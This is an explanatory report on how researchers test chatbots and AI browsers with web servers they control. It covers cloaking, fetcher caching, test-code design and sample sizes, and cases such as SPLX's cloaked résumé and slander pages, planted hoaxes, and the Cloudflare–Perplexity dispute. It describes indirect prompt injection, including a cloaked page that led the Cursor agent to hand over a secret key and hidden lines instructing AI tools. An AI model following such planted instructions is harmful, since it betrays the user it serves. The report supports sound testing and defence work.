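# Testing commercial chatbots with a deceptive web server: methods, ethics and law

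## What does it mean to test a chatbot with a server you control?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity answer many questions by fetching and reading web pages, and a growing number can also click links and fill in forms. Researchers can study these systems by publishing a page on a server they control, sending a chatbot to it and recording what happens. The page may contain an invented fact or a line that people cannot see, or the server may send the chatbot a different version from the one a person gets.

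A *controlled server* is a web server run by the tester, who decides what each visitor sees and keeps the log of requests. The *vendor* is the company that operates the system being tested. An *agent* is a chatbot or AI browser that fetches pages and can do things such as follow links or fill in forms.

The method suits commercial chatbots because outsiders cannot inspect them. A tester sees the chatbot's request arrive at the server and its answer appear in the chat, and has to infer what happened in between.

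### The path of a request

Suppose a tester puts up a web page about a fictional lighthouse museum. The page lists opening hours and ends with a *test code*, a random string that no model could guess. She gives a chatbot the page's address and asks it for the Sunday hours and the code.

The tester's server receives nothing until the model sends a fetch request. According to *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, a question that points to a particular page triggers a fetch. If the question is general, such as how lighthouses work, the model answers it directly and the tester's log stays empty. Claude also cannot fetch an address it made up, only one that has already appeared in the conversation, for instance in the user's message or in the results of an earlier search or fetch.

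The vendor's *fetcher*, a program that requests pages on the chatbot's behalf, contacts the museum's server; the user's computer does not. OpenAI's fetcher is named ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic has one named Claude-User. Both companies also run crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect pages for training whether or not anyone has asked a question, so a tester has to distinguish the two kinds of visit in her log. Each program sends its name in a *user-agent string*, a line of text included with the request. The name is self-declared and can be false. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that the fetcher of xAI, the company behind Grok, presents itself as an ordinary browser.

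The tester controls every part of the web server's reply, which consists of a status code (success, error, moved elsewhere), headers that describe the content, and the content itself. She can return the museum page or pretend that it is missing. She can also redirect the fetcher to another address, change the Sunday hours between requests, or return one page to ChatGPT-User and another to all other visitors.

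The vendor's software then turns the page into text for the model, a step the tester does not control. Anthropic's tool extracts the text of PDFs and can cut a long document at a limit that the developer sets. It does not support pages that depend on JavaScript, the code that many sites use to fill in content after the page loads. A newer version lets Claude write a small program to pick out the relevant parts first. The model may therefore receive less than a person would see.

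The chatbot may also receive text that a person never sees on screen, because text in a hidden part of the page can survive the conversion. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven AI browsers and found that two of them, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome, read hidden elements.

The text then joins the model's *context*, the running text from which the model produces its reply. If the answer includes the test code, somebody's fetcher read the page. The answer may also cite the museum's address, but a user who clicks the citation gets the version the server returns to browsers, which may differ from what the model read.

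Vendors also keep copies of pages. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a page that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI had fetched for one account could be used to answer a question from another account. A stranger who asked about the lighthouse museum the same afternoon might be told its Sunday hours without a new request appearing in the log.

### Why the model may obey the page

The context holds the vendor's standing instructions, the user's question and the text of the page as one sequence of words. As a result, language models cannot distinguish data from instructions, according to *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its attacks on several AI browsers.

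The firm compares this with cross-site scripting, an old attack in which a browser runs an outsider's text as part of a website's code. Web developers prevent it with software that automatically rewrites the few characters that could start a command, so the browser displays the text instead of running it. English has no such characters to rewrite, and a request like "Enter your postcode below" reads the same whether it comes from an honest shop or a thief.

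A vendor also couldn't solve the problem by having the model ignore every instruction on every page, because people send agents to recipes, manuals and order forms so that the agent will follow them. The model has to judge whether the user would want each instruction carried out, using only the text, part of which may come from someone trying to mislead it.

"Cannot" is probably too strong for current products. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, mark outside text as separate from the user's words, and run separate detectors, and models do refuse many of these instructions. But these defences only make failure rarer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call the contest an arms race and caution that an agent that declined a simple instruction on a page in their tests might still follow a more sophisticated one. A tester therefore learns little from one refusal, but one success is enough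 to prove that an agent can follow planted instructions.

### Cloaking and indirect prompt injection

*Cloaking* means serving one version of a page to people and another to a chosen kind of visitor, such as an AI fetcher. In a harmless case, the museum's server sends every browser the usual page but adds a sentence about the museum's cat, Biscuit, when the user-agent string contains "ChatGPT-User". If the chatbot can name the cat, it read the version meant for fetchers, because no ordinary browser received that sentence.

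*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) classifies cloaking by how the server recognises a visitor. The server can check the user-agent string, compare the visitor's network address with a list of known ones, or test whether the visitor runs JavaScript. The first two methods take little effort for large vendors' fetchers. OpenAI, for example, publishes the names and network addresses of its programs so that site owners can recognise them.

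AI browsers are harder to detect because they are real browsers. Zychlinski says agents are usually straightforward to detect, but *FP-Agent* (2026) gives reason to doubt this for AI browsers. In that study, Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents. The study's own detector caught all seven, partly by using differences in how agents type, scroll and move the mouse. A server can evidently tell an AI browser from a person, though it may have to monitor the visitor's behaviour for a while first.

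*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that an AI system reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. It is "indirect" because the user, who is the one deceived, doesn't type the manipulative text into the chat. As a harmless example, someone could add a line to a web page about garden birds telling AI tools to mention teapots in any summary. If a user asks for a summary and it mentions a teapot along with the robins and wrens, the injection has succeeded.

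Either technique can be used alone. The sentence about Biscuit contains no instructions, and the line about teapots could be shown to every visitor. Combining them makes a more serious attack, because a person who checks the page afterwards finds nothing wrong. Zychlinski tried the combination on an internal website. People saw ordinary technical documentation, while the coding agent Cursor received a page demanding a secret key stored on the user's machine, presented as a login step. The attack worked with all three models he tried, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He does not give the number of attempts, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

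### Three kinds of test

In an *own-account test*, the tester uses their own account to send the agent to their own page, with invented data. Examples include the lighthouse museum test and most of the work of Chen and colleagues, who served pages of synthetic prose and codes from two servers of their own. When they needed a second app account, they used a volunteer's, which they set up and operated themselves.

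A *lookalike test* uses a page that imitates a real company, service or person. For example, to find out whether an agent checks whose website it is on, a tester might build a page with the name and colours of a national railway, host it at an unrelated address, and include an invented rule that refunds expire after nine days. She then asks the agent about refunds. The railway has to be real, because otherwise the agent would have no genuine site to prefer.

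An *open trap* is a test page that acts on any agent that visits, including agents working for strangers. A tester might publish an article on sourdough, let search engines list it, and add a request that visiting AI agents sign a guestbook with their product name and current task. After a month, she would have evidence of real use that no laboratory test could provide, but she would also have a list of what strangers had asked their assistants to do.

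Each design touches a different set of people.

| Party | Own-account test | Lookalike test | Open trap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester | Supplies the account, the page and the data | Supplies the page and borrows someone else's identity for it | Supplies only the page |
| Vendor | Its fetcher and model do the work | Its fetcher and model do the work | Several vendors' systems may arrive without notice |
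| Vendor's other users | May receive a stored copy if they ask about the same page | May receive a stored copy with a false claim about a real body | Their own agents act on the page |
| Imitated organisation | None | Its name and reputation are at stake | None, unless the page is also a lookalike |
| Strangers | May stumble on the page | May take the page for the real one | May have their tasks or data exposed |

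A test can be both a lookalike and an open trap. "Lookalike" describes the page, and "open trap" describes whose agents it acts on, so the railway page also becomes an open trap if the tester lets search engines list it and waits for other people's agents to visit. Being open to the public does not by itself make a page a trap, however. Chen and colleagues also logged unrelated visitors, but their pages held nothing that could lead a passing agent to do anything, and they analysed only the requests that carried a tag from their own test addresses.

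### Where the method comes from

Cloaking is much older than chatbots. Website owners used it to climb search engine rankings. The server recognised the search engine's crawler by its user-agent string and returned a page written to rank well, while people got the standard one. Phishing sites used cloaking to show security scanners an innocent page. A tester who cloaks a page uses the same technique, usually on an agent she has sent there herself.

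The open trap has a different origin, the *honeypot*, which is a computer or file that defenders use to attract and study intruders. In the 1980s Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, filled a directory with invented files about a military network to keep a hacker connected long enough to trace. The comparison makes the open trap seem a little more justified than it is, because Stoll's hacker had broken in, whereas someone whose agent happens to visit a page about sourdough has done nothing wrong.

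Experiments on chatbots began in earnest in early 2023, when Microsoft released Bing Chat, which could search the web and read pages. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added a line to his home page in a colour that made it invisible to people. The line asked Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel, and Bing did. It was a joke, but in this report's terms it was a very mild open trap, because anyone who asked Bing about Riedl could have received the same answer.

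The same year, Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They argued that an attacker can inject prompts without access to the conversation, just by placing text where the system will retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat and on applications they had built themselves.

These early demonstrations used systems that could do little beyond talk. Today's agents can also act in accounts where the user has logged in. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists what an agent built into a browser can reach: saved credentials, email, calendars and financial accounts. All seven products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested could see pages as the logged-in user sees them, although Atlas's agent mode could do so only when the user had logged in. Browsers store cookies, small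 files that websites use to verify who is visiting, and Trail of Bits found that AI browsers automatically reuse them for the agent's requests.

Some vendors have narrowed this access. Claude for Chrome blocks the agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks, and according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*, Anthropic's newer built-in browser gives users finer control over which parts of their online identity the agent can use. But a planted line that once made a chatbot write a silly sentence about time travel could now make an agent send a message or open a mailbox. A tester who works with such an agent needs dedicated accounts filled with invented data, because a successful instruction will affect whatever accounts the agent is logged in to.

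## How is such a test built, and what does the server log prove?

Each trial produces two records, the server's log and the chatbot's answer. Either can be misleading on its own, because a fetcher may download a page that the model never uses, and a chatbot may get a museum's opening hours right by guessing. A good design therefore links each answer to one page, one version of that page and, where possible, one request.

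The fullest example is the study by Chen and colleagues, who ran their trials between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They sent most of their questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through the companies' APIs, which let a program submit questions automatically. For consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, a researcher typed each question by hand. The API charges came to about $400, so a small team could afford a test of this kind.

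### Two servers and one change at a time

The team ran two web servers with the same pages. One stood behind Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for websites, and the other received requests directly. They needed both because a relay can alter what passes through it. For instance, Cloudflare removed a version label from the pages, and when the team made its server stop halfway through a page, Cloudflare sent the fetcher an error message. The team ran every experiment behind Cloudflare first, then repeated it unchanged on the direct server. The findings agreed except on two of the deliberate faults.

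Their standard page is a short HTML document of fixed prose. Each experiment changes one property of it, such as its length, its file format or the status code sent with it, and leaves the rest alone. Changing only one property can be hard. When the team served the same text in eight formats, OpenAI's system could not use the Markdown, XML, CSV and Word versions. But converting a page to Markdown changes both the characters in the file and the label that identifies the file type to the fetcher, so either could have been the cause. The team then served the same file under five labels. OpenAI's system read it under the labels for HTML and plain text and rejected it under the other three, so the label alone determined whether the system read the file.

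The team also checked that they were testing the right company's software. They sent some of their questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions on to many vendors' models. From the user-agent strings in their log, they found that OpenRouter uses its own fetcher instead of the vendor's for some models. They dropped DeepSeek from the API tests because the results would have described OpenRouter's fetcher, not DeepSeek's.

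Nearly every trial used the same prompt, a request to quote the page's identifier and one test code exactly. A program could then score the answers by comparing strings, without judging whether an answer was "close enough". A call that took longer than five minutes counted as a failure. Testers need to set rules like these before the first trial, because deciding afterwards which failures to discard can shift the result in either direction.

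### Addresses, tags and test codes

Each trial used a page with a new identifier, and the page's address ended in a tag for the vendor under test. If a request for that address arrived just after the team had sent the address to Grok, they attributed the request to Grok, whatever name the visitor gave.

The tag is essential for identifying xAI's requests, which carried one of two ordinary user-agent strings, for Safari or Chrome on a Mac. A tester who searched her log for "Grok" would find nothing and might conclude that Grok had never visited. If she had cloaked the page by user-agent string, Grok would have received the version for people. xAI's fetcher also used 7,774 network addresses for 8,286 requests, spread across about 1,260 networks. Of the 100 requests the team looked up by hand, 62 came from internet and phone providers, the kind households use.

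The form of the tag also matters. Anthropic's system treated an address with "utm_source" added, a label marketers use to track where visitors come from, as the same page as the address without it. Its fetcher also removed some similar labels before downloading anything. A tester who used such labels to separate thirty trials could end up asking thirty questions about one page. An ordinary random tag produced a separate page at all three vendors.

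Suppose the tester makes eight-character codes from 32 symbols (the letters and digits, minus four that people confuse, such as O and 0). There are 32⁸ possible codes, so a model that had never seen the page would have roughly one chance in 1.1 trillion of producing the right one. A single correct code is therefore enough to show that the model had seen the page. A detail such as "closes at four on Sundays" is much weaker evidence, because it is true of many museums and a model could guess it.

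Chen and colleagues computed each code from a secret key, the page's identifier, the page's version number and the code's position on the page. Nobody can reproduce the codes without the key. Each position has its own code, so an answer containing a code from halfway down a page shows that the model's copy extended at least that far. The codes also change when the page is edited, so the answer shows which version the model had.

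The team put five codes at intervals through pages of up to 2 megabytes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models returned all five at every length, but on the 1- and 2-megabyte pages Grok returned only the codes in the first half megabyte. The server log alone could not have revealed this, because the server had delivered the whole page each time.

None of the three chatbots' answers included codes that JavaScript added to the page. Their fetchers never requested the separate script file that one version of the page needed. The answers also omitted codes written as readable text inside a script block in the page's source, probably because the vendors' software removes such blocks when it converts a page to text. If a tester's website builder delivers text through scripts, the chatbots may receive a blank page. Testers should put their material in plain HTML and include a code in it to check that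 the chatbot received the text.

### Reading the log and the answer together

A tester who gives each version its own code and each trial its own address can sort her results by what the server log and the chatbot's answer contain.

| Request during the trial? | What the answer contains | Likeliest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | The current code | The model read the current page |
| Yes | An older code, or an error the tester has since fixed | The fetcher downloaded the new page, but the model answered from an older copy |
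| Yes | No code | The vendor's software rejected or shortened the page, or the model left the code out |
| No | A correct code | The model read a copy that the vendor or somebody else already held |
| No | No code | The system did not try the page, or had remembered an earlier failure |

All of these occurred in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The most surprising is probably a request followed by an old answer. When the team edited a page and OpenAI's fetcher downloaded the new version, about 60% of the answers to the question that prompted the download still quoted the old one. These answers used about a third less input text than up-to-date answers and arrived sooner, as if the model had read no new page. The team suggest that the system answers from a copy it already has and uses the download to update that copy for the next person who asks. They call this only a possible explanation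 because they could not see inside OpenAI's system.

With one Gemini model, Google's fetcher downloaded the complete test page nine times, but each time Google's tool returned an error and the model replied that it could not open the page. An older Gemini model at first failed without sending any request, then began to work days or weeks later, although the team had changed nothing. The team left Google out of most of the controlled tests because they could not tell whether its system was using a stored copy or its tool was broken.

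A citation does not prove that a chatbot read the page, so it cannot replace a code. In separate tests on public websites, Grok cited the page in nearly every answer, yet in 46% of them it said that it could not read the page.

The number of requests also doesn't equal the number of questions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers usually sent one request per question, but xAI's sent a median of six, overlapping in time, so thirty questions to Grok would leave about 180 entries in the log. If the tester's server changes the page after each request, the fetcher may receive several versions for a single question. Errors can add more requests. After a general server error, OpenAI's fetcher retried, sending three to eight requests in total, while Anthropic's stopped after one. When the team set up an endless redirect, Anthropic's fetcher followed it nine times and xAI's between 57 and 77.

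### How a stored copy spoils a trial

Suppose the tester with the lighthouse museum wants to know whether a chatbot uses a notice at the bottom of a page as often as one at the top. The museum normally closes at four on Sundays, and she invents a notice that it will close at noon this week. She asks when the museum closes on Sunday and counts how often the answer mentions noon. Then, in the same chat, she asks for the code printed beside the notice. If the chatbot answered "four" but can supply the code, it had the notice and failed to use it.

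She first puts the notice in the opening paragraph. She then moves it to the bottom, keeps the page at the same address, and asks again in a new chat.

| Time | Position of the notice | Address | Request in the log | Answer | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00 | Top | First address | Yes | Noon | Version 1 |
| 14:10 | Bottom | First address | No | Noon | Version 1 |
| 14:15 | Bottom | New address | Yes | Four | Version 2 |

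In the trial at 14:10, the chatbot answered from the copy of the page it had stored at 14:00, in which the notice was at the top. The empty log and the old code show this. Judging from the answers alone, we would think the chatbot had found the notice at the bottom of the page, where it was by then. With a new address, the chatbot has to fetch the current page, and it misses the notice.

Waiting does not reliably solve the problem, because vendors keep copies of pages for very different periods. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's system answered from its copy for about 30 minutes and then fetched the page again. Anthropic's and xAI's systems gave outdated answers for a day or more, and Anthropic's kept every HTML page for over three days. A tester who changed her page on Monday evening and asked again on Tuesday morning would get an answer based on the new page from one vendor and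 the old page from another, and might wrongly report this as a difference between the models.

Switching to a new account does not always force a fresh fetch either. The three vendors' APIs reused pages across accounts in every completed trial, and so did the ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral apps. Gemini's app reused a page only within one account. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page afresh every time.

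Websites can attach a header to a page to tell visitors not to keep a copy. The team tried 19 settings of this header, and the choice of setting made no difference to how OpenAI's or xAI's systems behaved. It made no difference to Anthropic's either until 15 October, but in all six runs from 17 October onward, Anthropic's system fetched pages marked "no-store" again for every question. It still reused pages marked "private", which a cache serving many people is not supposed to keep.

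The team mentions no announcement from Anthropic, and a tester can easily mistake a change like this for a result. If she had tried the notice at the top on 15 October and at the bottom on 17 October, the vendor's change would have coincided with hers. She can guard against this by alternating between the two positions throughout and recording the date and model version for each trial. Alternating also spreads any slow hours or outages across both positions.

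Vendors' systems store errors as well as pages. The team served an error at a new address, repaired the page after the first question and asked again. Anthropic's system sent no new request for as long as the team kept trying, up to about 11 hours, and still reported that the page was broken. OpenAI's sent none for about 25 minutes, then fetched the repaired page, but in 70% of the trials its answer still described the original error. xAI's recovered promptly from two kinds of error but not from "page not found". If the museum's server returns a single error, the address may be useless for the rest of the day, and the tester might mistake the chatbot's reply for a refusal.

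Using a new address for every trial avoids nearly all of this. To study the stored copies, the team asked about the same address twice, asking for a different code the second time. The first answer had not contained that code, so the system could not be repeating that answer. If it replied correctly without sending the server a new request, it had kept a copy of the page.

Testing live agents that operate a browser requires a further check. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out which defences stop such agents, so they had to be certain whether each agent had really got in. Their sites generated a new identifier on every visit. They counted a visit as successful only if the agent submitted a form with the current identifier and the cookie it had received on arrival. An agent working from a stored page would have had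 the wrong identifier.

### How many runs are enough?

Chen and colleagues ran each condition at least three times, which was reasonable for much of what they studied. A fetcher either can run JavaScript or it can't, so three matching trials on two servers, with no request for the script file, leave little doubt that it can't.

A model's answer, however, can vary when the same question is repeated. Suppose the tester tries the notice at the bottom of the page three times and the chatbot never mentions it. If its true rate of mentioning the notice is *p*, the chance of three misses in a row is (1 − *p*)³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 63%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 63%, so the chatbot might still mention the notice more often than not.

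With 30 trials and no mentions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 9.5%. She would need 59 trials to get the limit below 5% and 299 to get it below 1%. This matters most for safety claims. A claim that the agent never followed the planted instruction means little after three attempts, and even after 30 it is compatible with an agent that obeys one time in eleven.

Now suppose the chatbot mentions the notice in 12 of 30 trials. That is 40%, but the 95% range for the true rate, calculated by the Wilson method, is roughly 25% to 58%. If it mentions the notice in 18 of 30 trials when the notice is at the top, the range is about 42% to 75%. The two ranges overlap, and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if position made no difference. She should report both counts and say that the question is open. If the chatbot had mentioned the notice at the top in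 27 of 30 trials, she could be confident that position matters.

The same caution applies to the study's less regular results. Grok's app reused a page within one account in one run out of three and shared it between accounts in two out of three. This difference is not good evidence that the app shares pages more readily with strangers than with their original owner, which would be odd, because one success in three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%.

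All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. A chatbot asked thirty questions about one address may read the same stored copy each time, in which case the tester learns a lot about how the model treats that copy but almost nothing about how reliably the fetcher delivers the page. A sound test therefore needs a separate address for each run, which means 180 addresses for two positions and three vendors with 30 runs of each combination.

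A large sample also cannot make up for a narrow setting. Both servers in the study used new domains with no reputation, and vendors may treat an established newspaper or shop differently. The team tried to confirm their findings on 90 busy public homepages, but had no server logs for them. Only Anthropic's system reported when it had fetched a page. For the others, the team could not reliably tell an old answer from a wrong one, which shows how much a tester gains by owning the server.

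### Whose request was it?

A tag in the address connects a request with a question. It does not identify the company whose computer sent the request, because a vendor can hire another firm to fetch pages. This limit matters mainly when the tester accuses a vendor of disguising itself.

A server can recognise a visitor without trusting its name by looking for a *fingerprint*, a combination of technical details that differs between programs. For example, a program starting an encrypted connection lists the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of the list depend on the software. Fayolle and colleagues combined such details from the connection, the request and the browser, and could distinguish all six agents they tested from people and from each other. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot. But a fingerprint identifies software, so it may not distinguish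 between two companies that rent the same software.

This is the central issue in a dispute that began in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity, the maker of an AI search engine, of getting around websites' restrictions. Some of Cloudflare's customers had barred Perplexity in *robots.txt*, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, and had also blocked its two declared programs by name. They complained that Perplexity still seemed to have their content.

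Cloudflare describes its test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). It bought several new domains, kept them out of search engines and did not publicise them. Each had a robots.txt file barring all automated visitors and separate rules blocking Perplexity's declared crawlers. Cloudflare's staff then asked Perplexity about the domains, and it described their contents in detail. According to Cloudflare, when a declared crawler was blocked, requests followed from a client identified as Chrome on a Mac, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list.

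Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. Its fetcher requested robots.txt, which banned crawling, and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the ban but put up a block page, the fetcher stopped again, and no disguised visitor followed. The comparison shows that the pages did not leak to every chatbot.

Besides using decoys, the company used machine learning and network signals to derive a fingerprint of the disguised visitor, then looked for it across its customers' traffic. It reported 3 to 6 million matching requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared program, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

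In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity rejected Cloudflare's analysis, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken other people's traffic for Perplexity's. It said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a firm that rents out browsers running in the cloud. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that a program that fetches a page because a user has just asked about it is acting as that user's assistant and should not be treated as a crawler. It said, too, that Cloudflare had hidden its methods and declined to answer questions.

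The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Perplexity disputes the count and does not mention the decoy domains. It says it sent some requests through BrowserBase, and Cloudflare's decoys could have received a few of them. A fingerprint taken from those visits might then have matched the traffic of every other BrowserBase customer. In that case, the decoy test would be right and Cloudflare's figure of 3 to 6 million would be wrong. This is conjecture, since neither company published data that would confirm it, and Perplexity's figure of 45,000 is as hard to check as Cloudflare's.

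The evidence from the decoys favours Cloudflare. A new domain is not perfectly secret, because the authorities that issue security certificates publish the names of the sites they certify, and bots watch those lists. An unrelated bot could therefore have sent a stray request under the name "Chrome", but that would not explain how the page's contents got into Perplexity's answers. The argument about assistants doesn't explain the disguise either, since Perplexity already had a declared program, Perplexity-User, for pages that users ask about.

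Still, Cloudflare left out much of what an outsider would need to check its test. It did not state how many domains it used, how many questions it asked or how often the disguised visitor appeared, and it published no log. Giving each question its own address and test code, and listing the time of each question beside the time of the request, would have shown that a particular query to Perplexity set off a particular visit from "Chrome". A published log would also have been the best answer to Perplexity's accusation that Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, was seeking publicity.

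The finding about ChatGPT may no longer hold. A year later, Chen and colleagues saw no request for robots.txt from ChatGPT's fetcher, and by then OpenAI had stated in its documentation that the file's rules "may not apply" to visits that a user starts. OpenAI may have changed its practice in between, but the tests also differed. Cloudflare's robots.txt barred visitors, whereas the file on both of Chen and colleagues' servers allowed everything. Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but they only found that they saw no request for it from either company's fetcher. They did not test whether either fetcher would open a page that the file had closed. xAI's fetcher may even have requested the file without being recognised, because it looks like a browser and a request for robots.txt cannot carry a tag.

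### A marked post in Google's results

In 2025, Reddit suspected that Perplexity was obtaining Reddit posts from Google's search results. Attribution was harder in this case because Reddit cannot see Google's server logs.

According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 October in a federal court in New York, the company wrote a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl and that was available nowhere else on the internet. Reddit alleges that Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents within hours, and compares the post to a marked banknote that police trace after a robbery. In this report's terms, the post was a cloaked page intended for Google's crawler. The evidence was Perplexity's answers together with the absence of any visit from Perplexity.

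If Reddit's restriction worked, the text of the post must have passed through Google, and a few hours leave little time for someone to find an obscure post and copy it elsewhere. But the post can't show who took the text from Google. Reddit allows for this uncertainty by saying that Perplexity "and/or" the other defendants, three companies that sell scraped data, must have collected it from the results pages.

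Reddit relies on other evidence for the missing link. One of the three companies, SerpApi, named Perplexity as a customer on its website. According to records that Reddit subpoenaed from Google, SerpApi visited results pages containing Reddit material about 1.8 billion times in the first 13 days of July 2025. This evidence makes SerpApi a plausible supplier, but it does not show that the test post passed through SerpApi's systems. The complaint also omits details that a research paper would give, such as the text of the post, the number of queries and whether Reddit asked other chatbots the same questions. If the post consisted of ordinary sentences, its "contents" are weaker proof than a random code would be.

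Perplexity has called its approach principled and responsible, NDTV reported. In 2026 the court allowed most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity to continue, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). At that stage the judge had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible, not whether the post proved them.

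## Do chatbots repeat false facts planted on a test page?

Commercial chatbots often repeat false facts planted on a test page. Testers have got them to call a fictional designer a saboteur and to suggest a disease that does not exist. The harm in these tests is a wrong answer, since the chatbots only produce text.

The same wrong answer can have different causes. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that the lighthouse museum has closed for good. The museum's server may have sent the fetcher a different page from the one people see, in which case the model accurately reported what it received. Or the model may have relied on one bad page when it could have found better ones. Or the tester may have invented the museum, so the model had no other page to check against.

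Each cause calls for a different remedy. A vendor could detect an altered page by requesting it again under an ordinary browser's name. It could reduce reliance on a single bad page by having the model consult more pages. When only one page exists, the most a model can do is include that fact in its answer.

### A page that only the fetcher sees

In October 2025 the security firm SPLX published two tests of cloaking, which means sending AI fetchers a different page from the one people get. *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website for Zerphina Quortane, an invented designer from Portland, Oregon. The server showed people an ordinary portfolio, but it sent visitors it classified as AI systems a page calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur", with made-up project failures and ethical violations.

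ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, repeated the hostile version of the page. SPLX says it also tested ChatGPT and Perplexity, and that neither noticed anything wrong. It lists Comet, Perplexity's browser, among the visitors that would receive the hostile page, but gives no result for it. SPLX does not say how many trials it ran on any product, so the success rate is unknown.

A model that receives only one version of a page cannot detect that it differs from another, although SPLX blames the products for not checking the page. The user also sees only one version. Ivan Vlahov, an SPLX engineer, pointed out in CyberScoop's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content* that someone who clicks the citation gets the friendly portfolio and may assume that the chatbot made up the accusations.

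The firm's other test is better designed because it includes a comparison. SPLX invented a job, a set of criteria and five candidates, each with a résumé on a separate page. Four of the pages were the same for every visitor. The fifth, Natalie Carter's, showed AI visitors grander titles and added leadership claims. Atlas scored Carter 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. SPLX then downloaded the résumés that people see and gave those files to the same model, which scored her 26 and ranked her last.

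For the second ranking, Carter's résumé had changed and the model was reading files instead of web pages. The other four candidates scored 78, 38, 34 and 27 both times, which suggests that the switch to files made no difference. The exact match is a little surprising, because models tend to vary when they repeat a judgement. If SPLX asked for both rankings in one chat, the model may have reused its earlier scores. The firm reports one ranking for each condition and does not mention whether it started a new chat for the second.

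Even taken at face value, the result does not show that Atlas is unusually easy to deceive. Its task was to compare the résumés, not verify them, and a human recruiter given the inflated version would probably also have ranked Carter first.

How the server recognised Atlas is less clear, since AI browsers usually look like ordinary ones. SPLX says Atlas read the résumés in its "retrieval mode", so the requests may have come from ChatGPT's fetcher rather than the browser on the user's computer. If so, an Atlas agent that opened the page in a tab might have seen the honest résumé.

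OpenAI did not immediately answer CyberScoop's questions, and SPLX told CyberScoop that OpenAI had not replied to its earlier messages about similar research. Vlahov argued that OpenAI should verify websites and ban those that cloak, as Google does by dropping them from its search results. The article includes no comment from Perplexity.

### Subjects with only one source

A tester can get a false answer from a chatbot without cloaking. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. He cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. The others on his list were either invented or real reporters who had agreed to appear.

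According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the planted article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries Google places above its search results) were repeating its false ranking of hot dog eaters, but Claude was not.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for this subject, so one article can easily dominate it. A person who searched would have found the same page but, as Germain argued in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, would also have seen that the ranking's author had put himself at the top. A chatbot's summary can leave that clue out, and few people click through to the source.

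Germain said he contacted the companies, which told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. They evidently had not solved it by the time he was interviewed, after his BBC story had appeared. He mentioned a second article he had made up, about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. The host searched for it on the spot, and Google's AI Overview named two of the fictional officers and described their routines.

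The best-known scientific hoax of this kind is bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it in early 2024 and published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

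Unlike Germain's article, the preprints contained clear signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers states that it is made up. A chatbot that read the whole text therefore had good reason to doubt it, even with no other source, but it may have seen only a short extract, which is often all a search result supplies. Researchers also cited the condition as real in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the chatbots more confident, because the hoax now had a respectable source.

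She meant to show how material gets into training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train many models. This route is doubtful for the early answers, because they appeared within months of the first posts, and companies usually stop collecting training data well before they release a model. Live search seems more likely, at least for Copilot, which was built on Bing. The team could not check, because the blog posts and preprints were on other organisations' servers and it had no logs from them.

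### Leading questions and unread pages

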